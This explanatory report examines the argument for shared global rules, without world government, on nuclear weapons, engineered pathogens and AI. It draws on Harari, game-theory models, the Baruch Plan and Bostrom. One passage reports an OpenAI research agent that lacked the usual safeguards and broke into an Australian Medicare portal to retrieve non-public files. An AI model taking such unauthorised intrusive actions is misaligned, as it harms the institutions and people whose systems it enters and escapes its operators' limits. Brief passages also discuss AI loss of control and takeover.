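# Shared global rules without world government: the case for coordinating on nuclear weapons, bioengineering and AI

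## What does the argument for shared rules say?

Nuclear weapons, engineered organisms and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people far outside the country that builds them. One common proposal is that states should agree on rules for all three but keep their own governments, laws and borders, with no higher authority over them. Its best-known advocate is Yuval Noah Harari, a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem who wrote *Sapiens*, a bestselling history of humankind. He put it most plainly in a January 2020 speech at Davos, which the World Economic Forum published as *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020).

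A *transnational risk* is a danger that arises in one country and can harm people in others. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. Most transnational risks are far less severe. The Black Death may have killed a third of Europe's people, but European civilisation did not collapse, so it was not an existential catastrophe.

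*Shared rules* are common obligations that states accept while remaining sovereign. A *treaty regime* is a treaty and the bodies, inspections, export rules and habits that make it work. A *world government* is a single political authority over all states that can make laws and enforce them against those states. A *world federation* is a world government that handles only global matters and leaves the rest to national governments.

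### The three dangers

Nuclear war is the danger with the firmest evidence. A large exchange would kill people in the countries hit through blast, fire and radiation. Elsewhere the main danger would be hunger, because smoke from burning cities could dim the sun long enough to ruin harvests on continents where no bomb fell (a "nuclear winter"). Few people doubt that this would be a global catastrophe, but human extinction is much less certain. It depends on how much soot rises, how long it stays up and whether some populations could still feed themselves. The astronomer Carl Sagan pointed out in the 1980s that nobody can check the long-term consequences by experiment.

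With engineered organisms, the main fear is a pathogen, released by accident or on purpose, that spreads as easily as influenza and kills a far larger share of the people it infects. The influenza of 1918 killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of the world's population. An existential catastrophe would be unprecedented, and the case for that risk rests on what laboratories might someday be able to make. In *The age of disorder*, an essay for the New Statesman, Harari (2017) mentions "deadly new epidemics", but when he talks about bioengineering he usually means the genetic alteration of human beings. He told Euronews that the rich could become a different species from the poor, as Churm reported in *A.I. is as threatening as climate change and nuclear war*. That is existential only if remaking human nature counts as losing humanity's prospects, which is an ethical dispute more than a factual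 one. It isn't obviously transnational either, since an enhanced child in one country injures nobody in another and puts pressure on other countries only through competition.

Opinion is most divided about AI, and Harari's own account of the danger has shifted. At Davos in 2020 he warned of mass unemployment, of poor countries becoming "data colonies" of rich ones, and of dictatorships that monitor what their subjects feel. Of these, only a dictatorship that could never fall would clearly meet the definition of an existential catastrophe. He said then that he was not describing "robots rebelling against humans", but by October 2026 he was warning of something closer to that. In a conversation in London, published as The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he argued that AIs are agents that can make decisions by themselves, and that after a few wrong human choices they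 could soon control the world. His evidence was that no less intelligent creature has ever controlled a more intelligent one, as chickens don't control humans. This is suggestive at best, since humans design and train AIs, while chickens did not design or train humans. His host, the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, described herself as "pretty sceptical of AI doomers".

He has also described a loss that involves no deaths, in a conversation with Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. The Romanian news site Ziare.com covered the conversation in *Distrugerea omenirii de către AI va veni fără a ucide o singură persoană* (2026). In his account, nuclear weapons destroy physically, whereas with AI humanity could destroy itself mentally. Cities and businesses would carry on, but nobody would understand the financial and political systems that govern their lives, much as cows know nothing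 of the bond market. Someone who finds extinction by AI far-fetched could still take that seriously. It would take a further argument to show that the condition would be permanent.

### From distrust to global rules

Harari's own list differs slightly from this report's. At Davos he named nuclear war, ecological collapse and "technological disruption", which covered both AI and bioengineering. In other versions, he lists climate change instead of ecological collapse. No country can solve climate change alone either, but the mechanism is different. A government that cuts emissions gives up economic growth while others carry on. A government that holds back on weapons or powerful technologies also has to worry about what its rivals will do to it.

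The central step of the argument rests on that worry. A country may prefer that nobody build autonomous weapons, but it can't see into its rivals' laboratories, and it will fall behind if they build such weapons while it abstains. So it builds first, while insisting that it is one of the good guys. Its rivals reason the same way, and everyone ends up with the weapons they all wanted to ban. Harari told his audience that it doesn't matter who wins such a race, because "the loser will be humanity". National regulation can't prevent the race. In the New Statesman, Harari gave the example of a US ban on genetically engineering human embryos, which would not bind scientists in North Korea. He thought the United States would be tempted to break its own ban if their work gave North Korea a large economic or military advantage.

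From this he drew a general claim, which he repeated almost word for word a year later in *We need a post-liberal order now* (2018), an essay for the *Economist*: if even one country takes a high-risk, high-gain path, others "will be forced to follow". This probably holds only where the technology gives a decisive advantage. Where it does hold, shared rules are more urgent but also harder to achieve, because a rule that binds every state but one would fail.

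The *Economist* essay and the Davos speech also propose somewhat different remedies. In 2018 Harari wrote that only greater trust between countries could prevent destructive arms races. If Germany promised France that it had no secret killer-robot laboratory under the Bavarian Alps, the French would probably believe it, and he argued that Americans and Chinese need to reach the same level of trust. In 2020 he instead called for rules, saying that "good nationalists" must now also be globalists and that globalism means "a commitment to some global rules" that regulate relations between nations without denying what is unique to each. He didn't explain how trust and rules fit together. The order matters because if rules only work between states that already trust each other, Washington and Beijing are a long way from having any. The French and German case suggests that rules can come before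 trust, since (as Harari had written in 2017) the Europeans first built "a mechanism that ensures continental harmony".

Harari's model for global rules is the football World Cup. People are fiercely loyal to their national team, but France can't play Croatia unless both accept the same rules. "If you like the World Cup - you are already a globalist," he said at Davos. Two years later, in Air Mail's interview *A Brief History of Yuval Noah Harari* (2022), he called the tournament "a model for good nationalism" and added that the offside rule was made up by people and didn't come down from heaven. The comparison works well against politicians who tell voters to choose between their country and the world, because football fans support their country while accepting shared rules. It gives much less reason to expect states to comply, since a state that secretly breaks a weapons ban may gain in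 a way that a team playing by its own rules cannot.

Harari cites the decline of war as evidence that states can cooperate on something harder than football. For most of history, he says, any two neighbouring countries might plausibly have gone to war within the year, and "peace" meant only that they hadn't yet. Today, in his view, nobody can imagine France and Germany fighting next year. Government budgets reflect the change. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (Klein, 2026), an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein, he put average military spending in the early 21st century at 6 to 7 percent of government budgets, compared with about 10 percent for health care.

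It is hard to say how much of this was due to rules. In 2017 Harari gave a large share of the credit to the atomic bomb, which frightened governments into restraint, and governments can fear retaliation without a treaty. He has also become gloomier about the order he cites as proof. At Davos he compared it to a house that everybody lives in and nobody repairs, and by May 2026 he was telling Klein that it was "failing", though not yet completely.

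In the same interview, Harari argued against the rival view that peace comes from hierarchy, with the weak doing what the strong demand. He replied that leaders constantly misjudge who is strong, as the Americans did in Vietnam and Vladimir Putin did when he expected to crush Ukraine in 48 hours. Such a system also pushes every country to arm, because weakness becomes fatal. His talks on AI have also returned to the subject of trust. In March 2025 he asked a Japanese audience how people could restore trust among themselves before anyone develops superintelligent AI, according to Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025). In *AI and the Paradox of Trust*, transcribed by Scraps from the Loft, he said AI developers tell him that they can't trust their human competitors but can trust the superintelligences they are building.

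### World government, and others who share the view

Harari was once more favourable to world government. One World Trust's *Is Yuval Harari Really Against Global Democracy and Global Government?* quotes a 2012 edition of *Sapiens*, then titled *From Animals into Gods*. In it he called nearly 200 independent states "a hindrance rather than a help" and asked whether a single global government would be a simpler way to protect everyone's human rights. Later editions have different text, and in more recent interviews, quoted in the same post, he calls a single global government "really a bad idea", not just an unworkable one. The early passage was about human rights rather than existential risk, so he changed his mind about world government more than about the argument for shared rules.

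One reason he now gives is that democracy needs a sense of shared fate, which nations supply, and without which people have no reason to accept the result of an election. This fits awkwardly with his essays of 2017 and 2018, which argued that humanity needs a global identity and could acquire one, since people who have learned to feel loyal to 100 million strangers can learn to feel loyal to 8 billion. He gave as a model the European Union's constitution, which never came into force, with its peoples "united ever more closely". Such a union goes well beyond agreeing on a set of rules, as countries do for a tournament. One World Trust gives the federalist reply that he rejects a world state that replaces nations without considering a federation that keeps them.

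Jamie Metzl, an American writer on technology and geopolitics, takes a similar position but describes the institutions in more detail. In *Technological Revolutions and Global Governance*, he argues that pandemics, climate change, nuclear weapons, AI and synthetic biology all stem from states' failure to act collectively, and that solving any one of them alone would still leave humanity exposed to the rest. He wants each country to appoint a coordinator for common global challenges, and a new United Nations body to coordinate their work, grade every country's preparedness each year and manage emergencies. This body would have the backing of states but considerable autonomy. He does not want one universal system for regulating engineered biology, and he does not discuss world government. Metzl also notes that in May 2023 Sam Altman, a cofounder of the AI company OpenAI, and others called for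 national and international AI regulators modelled loosely on the nuclear ones. He welcomes the idea but warns that the nuclear efforts, though far better than nothing, "have also significantly failed".

### The argument in steps

Put together from these texts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nuclear war, engineered organisms and advanced AI threaten people in every country, and could threaten humanity's survival or its long-term prospects.
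2. No state, however powerful, can protect its people from these dangers by acting alone.
3. States race to build the dangerous technologies largely because each distrusts the others. In such a race restraint collapses, and everyone loses whoever wins.
4. Common rules would restrain the race, provided that each state has good reason to believe the others are keeping them.
5. States can agree on such rules, and keep them, while remaining sovereign.
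6. A world government would be a worse way to get the same restraint.

*Conclusion:* states should adopt shared rules for nuclear weapons, bioengineering and AI, and should not create a world government.

Premises 1 to 3 are close to Harari's words. The proviso in premise 4 comes from his *Economist* essay rather than the Davos speech, but the argument needs it, because a rule doesn't reduce distrust if nobody believes the others are keeping it. A supporter of world government could also accept the first four premises. Harari differs from the federalists in claiming that sovereign states will keep such rules and that world government would be worse. He has argued least for these two claims, supporting them with the example of a football tournament, a period of peace that he thinks is ending, and a few remarks in interviews.

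He also leaves the content of the rules largely open. At Davos he spoke of rules to prevent ecological collapse, regulate dangerous technologies and reduce global inequality, and gave killer robots and genetically engineered babies as examples of what a country might promise not to make. His most specific statement about AI since then came in London in October 2026, when he was asked whether AI development should stop or pause. He told The Nerve's audience that this was "obviously not what we advocate", since AI can do a lot of good in medicine and transport, but that nobody should race to superintelligence. A negotiator would want to know where useful AI ends and superintelligence begins. Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* reports that at Davos in 2026 he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, and warned of tension if some did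 and others refused. Legal personhood for AIs could be the subject of a global rule, though he raised it only as a question.

Harari says even less about enforcement. Football matches have referees, but he names no inspector for a laboratory under the Alps, no penalty and no body to decide whether a state has cheated.

It is also unclear who has to adopt the rules. The speeches address "nations", "humankind" and above all "we", which has drawn the complaint that nobody in particular is being asked to act. The main exception is the end of the *Economist* essay, where Harari gives voters four questions to put to politicians. Three are about what they will do about nuclear war, climate change and disruptive technologies, and the last is about their best and worst visions of the world in 2040. He says people shouldn't vote for a politician who can't answer. This gives identifiable people something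 to do, but only where elections decide who governs.

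## Why can't each country protect itself?

An *external harm* is one that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it, and nuclear winter would be an extreme example. The Global Priorities Project's report *Existential Risk* (2017) cites one model in which the United States and Russia use 4,000 nuclear weapons, the world cools by about 8°C and nobody can grow food for four or five years. In some models, even a regional war with 100 weapons would put two billion people at risk of starvation, though this estimate may be too pessimistic, according to the report.

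AI has so far caused much smaller external harms, and one of them reached Australia in June 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, an AI model that takes actions by itself, to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Then, in the early hours of 19 June, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, but OpenAI did not tell Australia until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox for tip-offs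 from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The harm was slight, but Australia could do little to prevent it at the source. It already had a law against computer intrusion, but it had no say in how an American company tested its models, and it heard nothing for twelve weeks. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after its discovery to "validating and investigating the facts". A government taskforce is now examining whether Australian law is fit for AI agents. A tougher law might well influence a company that wants Australian customers, but it would have much less effect on a developer with no business in the country.

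### Who pays for safety, and who gets it

Countries also have weak incentives to prevent harm to others. Safety from a global catastrophe is a *global public good*, meaning that nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's benefit doesn't reduce what others get. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the world, spread evenly over 50 countries. Each country gains $2 billion, so none will pay for the measure alone, even though the world would be $90 billion better off. Each would rather wait for somebody else to pay, which economists call free riding. National governments solve this problem within their borders with taxes, but no body can tax states, and treaties bind only the states that consent to them. The Global Priorities Project adds that most of the people who would benefit from preventing an existential catastrophe haven't been born, so they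 can't vote or pay for it.

A single country may still pay for a measure alone. In the same example, a country that expected a fifth of the benefit would gain $20 billion and might buy the measure. How much cooperation a good needs also depends on how countries produce it. The economist Scott Barrett distinguished five types of good in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduces his list.

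| Type | What supply depends on | Barrett's examples | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence, new knowledge, stopping an outbreak at its source | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The weakest country's effort | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Usually |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Limiting climate change, protecting the ozone layer | Yes |
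| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using nuclear weapons, not spreading them, banning some biotechnology research | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for oil tankers or for measuring time | No, once enough countries take part |

Nuclear weapons mostly call for mutual restraint. Guarding nuclear material is a weakest-link problem, because a thief will go to the worst-guarded store. Engineered pathogens seem to pose a similar problem, since the laboratory with the poorest containment can endanger everyone. However, a single capable country might develop a vaccine for the whole world.

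Genetic enhancement of humans is a more doubtful case. Anomaly (2009), reviewing Barrett's book, objects to its treating bans on genetic enhancement and on cloning for medical purposes as public goods. Everyone can recognise a public good as a benefit, whatever their morals, but people disagree about whether enhancement is bad at all. The objection applies equally to Harari's example of genetically engineered babies.

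AI Impacts divides the AI problem in two. Working out how to control a very capable system is a single-best-effort problem, since one country could find the method and publish it. Refraining from a race, or from seizing all the benefits, is a problem of mutual restraint. This division is helpful but slightly too optimistic about the technical part, because a published method protects nobody from a developer who leaves it out as too slow or expensive. Getting every developer to use the method is a weakest-link problem. AI Impacts also assumed that governments would lead AI development, but companies currently do.

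None of the three technologies fits the aggregate-effort type well, although the most encouraging precedent, the Montreal Protocol on ozone, does. Nearly every state has ratified the treaty, which took effect in 1989, and it has worked without a central enforcement body. Anomaly points out that it threatened trade sanctions against countries that stayed out, and that the chemicals it restricted had cheap substitutes. A government that gives up a decisive weapon has no cheap substitute for it.

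### A race between two countries

Harari's argument is mainly about restraint, and a small game shows why it is difficult. Two rivals, A and B, each choose whether to race for a powerful technology or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 1, because both have spent heavily and neither has gained an advantage. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

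| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If country A expects country B to hold back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If A expects B to race, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and B should reason the same way. Both race and get 1, when they could each have had 3 by holding back. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust doesn't help here, because a country gains the most from racing when it is certain its rival will hold back. Barrett (1999) wrote that in a single round of this game "decentralization is fatal to the collective good", though repeated dealings and a good chance of catching cheats can change that.

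Now suppose that if one or both countries race, there is a 3 percent chance of a catastrophe that reduces each country's payoff by 100. This risk lowers each country's expected payoff by 3.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
| A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B holds back, A now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so A does better to hold back. If B races, A gets −3 by holding back and −2 by racing, so A still does better to race. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they expect the others to leave.

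Against a restrained rival, racing yields 5 minus the expected loss from catastrophe, while restraint yields 3, so restraint is better once the expected loss passes 2. If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, that happens when its probability passes 2 percent. If two governments disagreed only about whether the risk is 1 percent or 3 percent, that would therefore be enough to start a race. The government that believes 1 percent expects 4 from racing against a restrained rival, so it races. The other government expects this and races too, because racing would then yield −2 and restraint −3.

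When A fears a larger loss, it also needs less trust in B to justify holding back. If the expected loss is 3, A should hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do the same is above 50 percent. If the expected loss is 11, a chance above 10 percent is enough.

All this assumes that a second racer adds no danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a pessimistic argument that depends on a similar assumption. It argues that in a contest where the winner takes nearly everything, a loss that falls on all players alike cancels out when each compares its options, so the only rational strategy is to race even at the risk of extinction. When B races, both of A's payoffs in the matrix do fall by the same 3, which gives A no reason to stop. But the loss doesn't cancel out when B holds back, because then A's choice decides whether there is any danger. And if a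 second racer adds danger, the loss may not cancel out in either case. Suppose the risk is 3 percent with one racer and 5 percent with two. If B races, A now gets −4 by racing and −3 by holding back, so A should stop even if B won't. For AI, it seems at least plausible that a second racer adds danger, since each extra developer is another chance of an accident and competition leaves everyone less time for safety work.

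More detailed models give the same general picture. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, with a 15 percent chance that a racing winner loses control of it. For evenly matched rivals and a winner who takes everything, at the lowest level of technological uncertainty plotted, the paper's formulas make a mutual pause stable once the harm from losing control is about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only above about 8.9 times. If the loser keeps 30 percent of the value, the first figure drops to about 0.8, so promising to share the benefits might also encourage restraint.

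These numbers depend heavily on the assumed chance of losing control. If it is 5 percent instead of 15 percent, the threshold rises from 1.6 to about 2.9. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe. Roussel and colleagues also argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising, citing open letters, polls of Americans and the new AI safety institutes that governments have founded. This is decent evidence about researchers and the American public, but weaker evidence about leaders in Washington and Beijing, whose beliefs are the ones that matter in the game.

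In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither firm gains by changing its own). At intermediate danger, racing and "pacing" are both equilibria, and at high danger only pacing is. Faster safety research and more patient firms favour pacing, while hidden progress makes it harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might extend to the United States and China. The firms in their model care only about lost profits, so a government that also counted its citizens' lives should be more willing to slow down.

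Another difficulty is that nobody knows where the danger starts. In laboratory experiments on climate cooperation, players pay to stay below a threshold beyond which everyone loses money. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups cooperate well when they know the threshold, and cooperation collapses when they don't. An uncertain threshold still produces more cooperation than no threshold at all. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* attributes the collapse to uncertainty about the threshold, which turns the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. AI developers have no agreed threshold, so each can persuade itself that one more step is safe.

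### What football leaves out

Football rules solve a coordination problem. A team that insists on its own offside rule gets no match, so no team gains by breaking away and the agreement requires no punishment. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models handle strategic dilemmas, likens setting standards to a coordination game, adopting safe practices to a stag hunt, and capability races to a prisoner's dilemma. The World Cup is a good model for setting standards. States could agree in the same way on a common format for reporting AI accidents, or on a channel for the reports, such as the one the United States announced with China in September 2026.

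Harari conceded at Davos that global rules on technology would be "much more difficult than football". If the technology race is a prisoner's dilemma, the comparison understates the problem, because states would still want to race after agreeing not to, whereas players who agree on a coordination rule want to follow it.

His description of an arms race assumes a milder problem than the first matrix does, because distrust alone drives it. A government that would abstain if its rivals did is in a stag hunt, where it lacks only trust. In the first matrix, it would build the robots even if it trusted everyone. Much therefore depends on whether governments believe his claim that humanity loses whoever wins. If they do, the comparison with football becomes much more reasonable, although a team can go home if its opponents reject the rules, while a state whose rival races in secret gets −3. The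 claim is easier to believe about a superintelligence that nobody can control than about killer robots, which might help the side that built them first.

### National defences and a technical lead

A sceptic could reply that countries can defend themselves without an agreement. A country that stores food, stockpiles vaccines or secures its computer networks keeps most of the benefit, so it has no reason to free ride. Its defences also work against states that cheat on treaties and against terrorists, who aren't bound by them.

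The Medicare case partly supports this view. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was a legacy system and the responsible minister has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Government systems had failed to detect the break-in, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice OpenAI's email. Australia can fix all of these problems by itself. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", and better security may well be the most useful response to incidents of this size.

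National defences become less effective as the danger grows. Few countries could store enough food for a four-year nuclear winter, and the survivors in the severe model live in parts of Australia and New Zealand, mostly because of geography. Closing borders and distributing vaccines would save many lives in an ordinary pandemic, but the Global Priorities Project notes that a pathogen able to ruin humanity's long-term future would probably cause symptoms late, so it would spread before anyone responded. Secure networks would help against today's AI agents, but it is much less clear whether they would hold against a system far more capable than the people defending them.

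Others would rely on a technical lead. Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" and pointed to Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion on the way to superintelligence. A leader with a comfortable margin could also slow down when its systems became dangerous. The same formulas partly support this, but they also show that a lead gives the follower more reason to continue. If one state would win 88 percent of the time when both behave alike, it prefers a mutual pause however small the harm from losing control, and it would pause even against a racing rival once that harm passed about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. Its rival would not join a pause until the harm reached about 3.6 times that value, compared with 1.6 times for equally matched states.

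*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that trying to win the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) makes rivals more likely to race, and that supporters of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning. A lead also doesn't protect a country from an accident in its own laboratories.

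## Why not create a world government?

A world government could tax free-riding states and punish those that break agreements, as national governments do with their own citizens. In the prisoner's dilemma between countries A and B, suppose an authority imposed a fine of 3 on any country that raced. Racing against a restrained rival would then yield 2 instead of 5, less than the 3 from holding back. Racing against another racer would yield −2, less than the 0 from holding back. Each country should now hold back whatever the other does, so it has to trust only the authority rather than its rival, though the authority must be strong enough to collect the fine.

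### The atomic scientists and the Baruch Plan

*Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) reports that the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein, who were among several early thinkers on nuclear war to want a world government, both leaned towards a strong one. Russell thought science was destabilising society so badly that "vast upheavals and appalling suffering" would follow unless four conditions were met: a single world government with a monopoly on all military force, rough economic equality, low birth rates everywhere, and room for individual initiative. He put world government first because he expected the other conditions to depend on it. He also told Einstein that germ warfare would probably soon be as dangerous as the hydrogen bomb.

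In 1947, the American writer James Burnham predicted that nuclear weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation or to a world empire with sole control of them (Jebari and Adler, 2025, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*).

The United States had made a narrower proposal in June 1946, when Bernard Baruch, a veteran presidential adviser, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* traces the plan to a State Department report written mainly by Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb. Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity in the world, starting with uranium. The authority would license and inspect harmless activities, and it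 alone could research atomic explosives.

International ownership would make inspection much easier. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant run by anyone else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what its owners intended. The remaining danger was that a government would seize one of the Authority's own plants. Baruch thought such a government might build a bomb within 12 months, so punishment had to be quick and certain. The UN Charter let any of the five great powers veto punishment, and he wanted an exception for atomic energy: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements."

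The plan was far from a world government, since states would have kept all their other powers. Within its one field, though, the Authority would have had more power over states than anything Harari proposes. Baruch left the penalties for the nations to decide and did not say whose army would impose them, and punishing a great power might have meant war.

The Soviet Union objected to losing the veto and to the order of events. Each government was asking the other to take the first large risk. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones once an adequate system of control was operating. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in a telegram that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. Only the United States had any stocks. Baruch had already told the commission that nobody would have faith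 in a treaty that merely outlawed the bomb.

Even delegates who liked the speech privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", Time reported. The commission voted 10–0 for the plan that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union had only one ally among the twelve members and could expect to lose any vote on whom to punish, which helps explain its position. The plan never took effect, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

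A better design might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, may not have thought an agreement was possible or even desirable. Governments later settled for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which leaves nuclear plants under national control.

### Technologies that treaties might not contain

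The best modern argument for going further is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in part), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew this in advance. If a sheet of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough, a physics student could have destroyed a city.

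Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, police can't reliably stop every small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade, so the hypothesis covers many disasters short of an existential catastrophe.

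He describes four ways this could happen.

| Source of the danger | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Very effective policing in every country |
| A few powerful states have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | Effective global governance |
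| Very many people each do slight harm | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
| A technology carries a danger that nobody foresaw | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, provided that others are cautious too |

Bostrom notes that the leading developer in an AI race might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to somebody more reckless. Treaties could in principle deal with this problem, because there are few powerful actors.

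Engineered pathogens are a much harder case for Harari's view. Bostrom imagines that a team of five semi-skilled people could make a pathogen in a year, and that a single release would kill billions. Every country would then have to stop every such team. One state that refused to sign a treaty, perhaps to protect its citizens' privacy, would leave everyone exposed, whereas a world government could overrule that state.

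Waiting for proof of the danger might also be fatal. Governments can take decades to agree, but a catastrophe could come with only hours or days of warning. Bostrom points out that the superpowers achieved only limited disarmament, even though they spent the Cold War in fear of annihilation and could have saved more than $10 trillion by getting rid of most of their nuclear weapons.

The protection he describes would be extremely intrusive. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI software watches for suspicious behaviour, and officers decide whether to send the police. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1 percent of its output. Without similar surveillance, a world government might still miss the five people with the pathogen.

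Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also takes no position on whether stronger surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall. His argument doesn't require democracy or consent, since in theory one superpower would do just as well if it were dominant enough to impose its will in an emergency. The argument therefore supports a certain kind of power, which a good or bad world government might have.

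The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance. Sundaram criticizes Bostrom for overlooking scientists' ability to govern themselves. In the 1970s, molecular biologists voluntarily postponed some experiments that combined DNA from different species, although nobody had yet shown that they were harmful. As far as anyone knows, the whole field kept to the pause. In 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety guidelines, which became the basis for much of the later regulation. But they left biological warfare off the agenda, and a profession's self-restraint does little to stop the rare person who wants to cause a disaster.

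### When rules become a kind of government

The difference between shared rules and world government is less sharp than Harari suggests. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all qualify.

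Bostrom would also count a moral code as a singleton, even without a central government, if every state followed it and it prescribed enough to coordinate the behaviour of the whole world. Such a code could spread by telling its followers to favour one another over everybody else. Once enough states followed it and could see who else did, the rest would benefit from joining, and eventually all of them would. In the game at the start of this section, losing trade worth 3 would deter a country from racing as much as a fine of 3 would.

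A ban on one class of weapons would not meet this definition, because it leaves nearly everything else uncoordinated. But Harari wants rules on several technologies, and the more firmly they bind, the less sovereignty states keep. A state can normally refuse to sign a treaty and can often withdraw from one. Rules that no state could refuse, leave or break would take away much of what Harari wants to preserve, while rules that a powerful state could easily leave might fail when the temptation was greatest. Shared rules and world government are therefore better seen as two ends of a scale.

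### Tyranny with no outside

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a league of free republics and rejected a single world monarchy. He thought laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

Modern critics fear that a totalitarian world government would not collapse. The economist Bryan Caplan, summarizing his work on totalitarianism for Econlib (2005), says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they didn't last very long. The Soviet government killed far fewer people after Stalin's death, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao died, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese resume relatively normal lives. A totalitarian world state might never moderate or fall in the same way. In Econlib (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance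 that one will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He argues that people who turn to world government to prevent other catastrophes could make this greater one more likely.

Bostrom's account of singletons explains why the tyranny might last. Today, when a state adopts a ruinous system, its rivals may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions may reach it, and reformers can point to better societies abroad. None of these checks would work against a bad world government. Good surveillance could also prevent a rebellion, which would remove much of Kant's reason for expecting a collapse.

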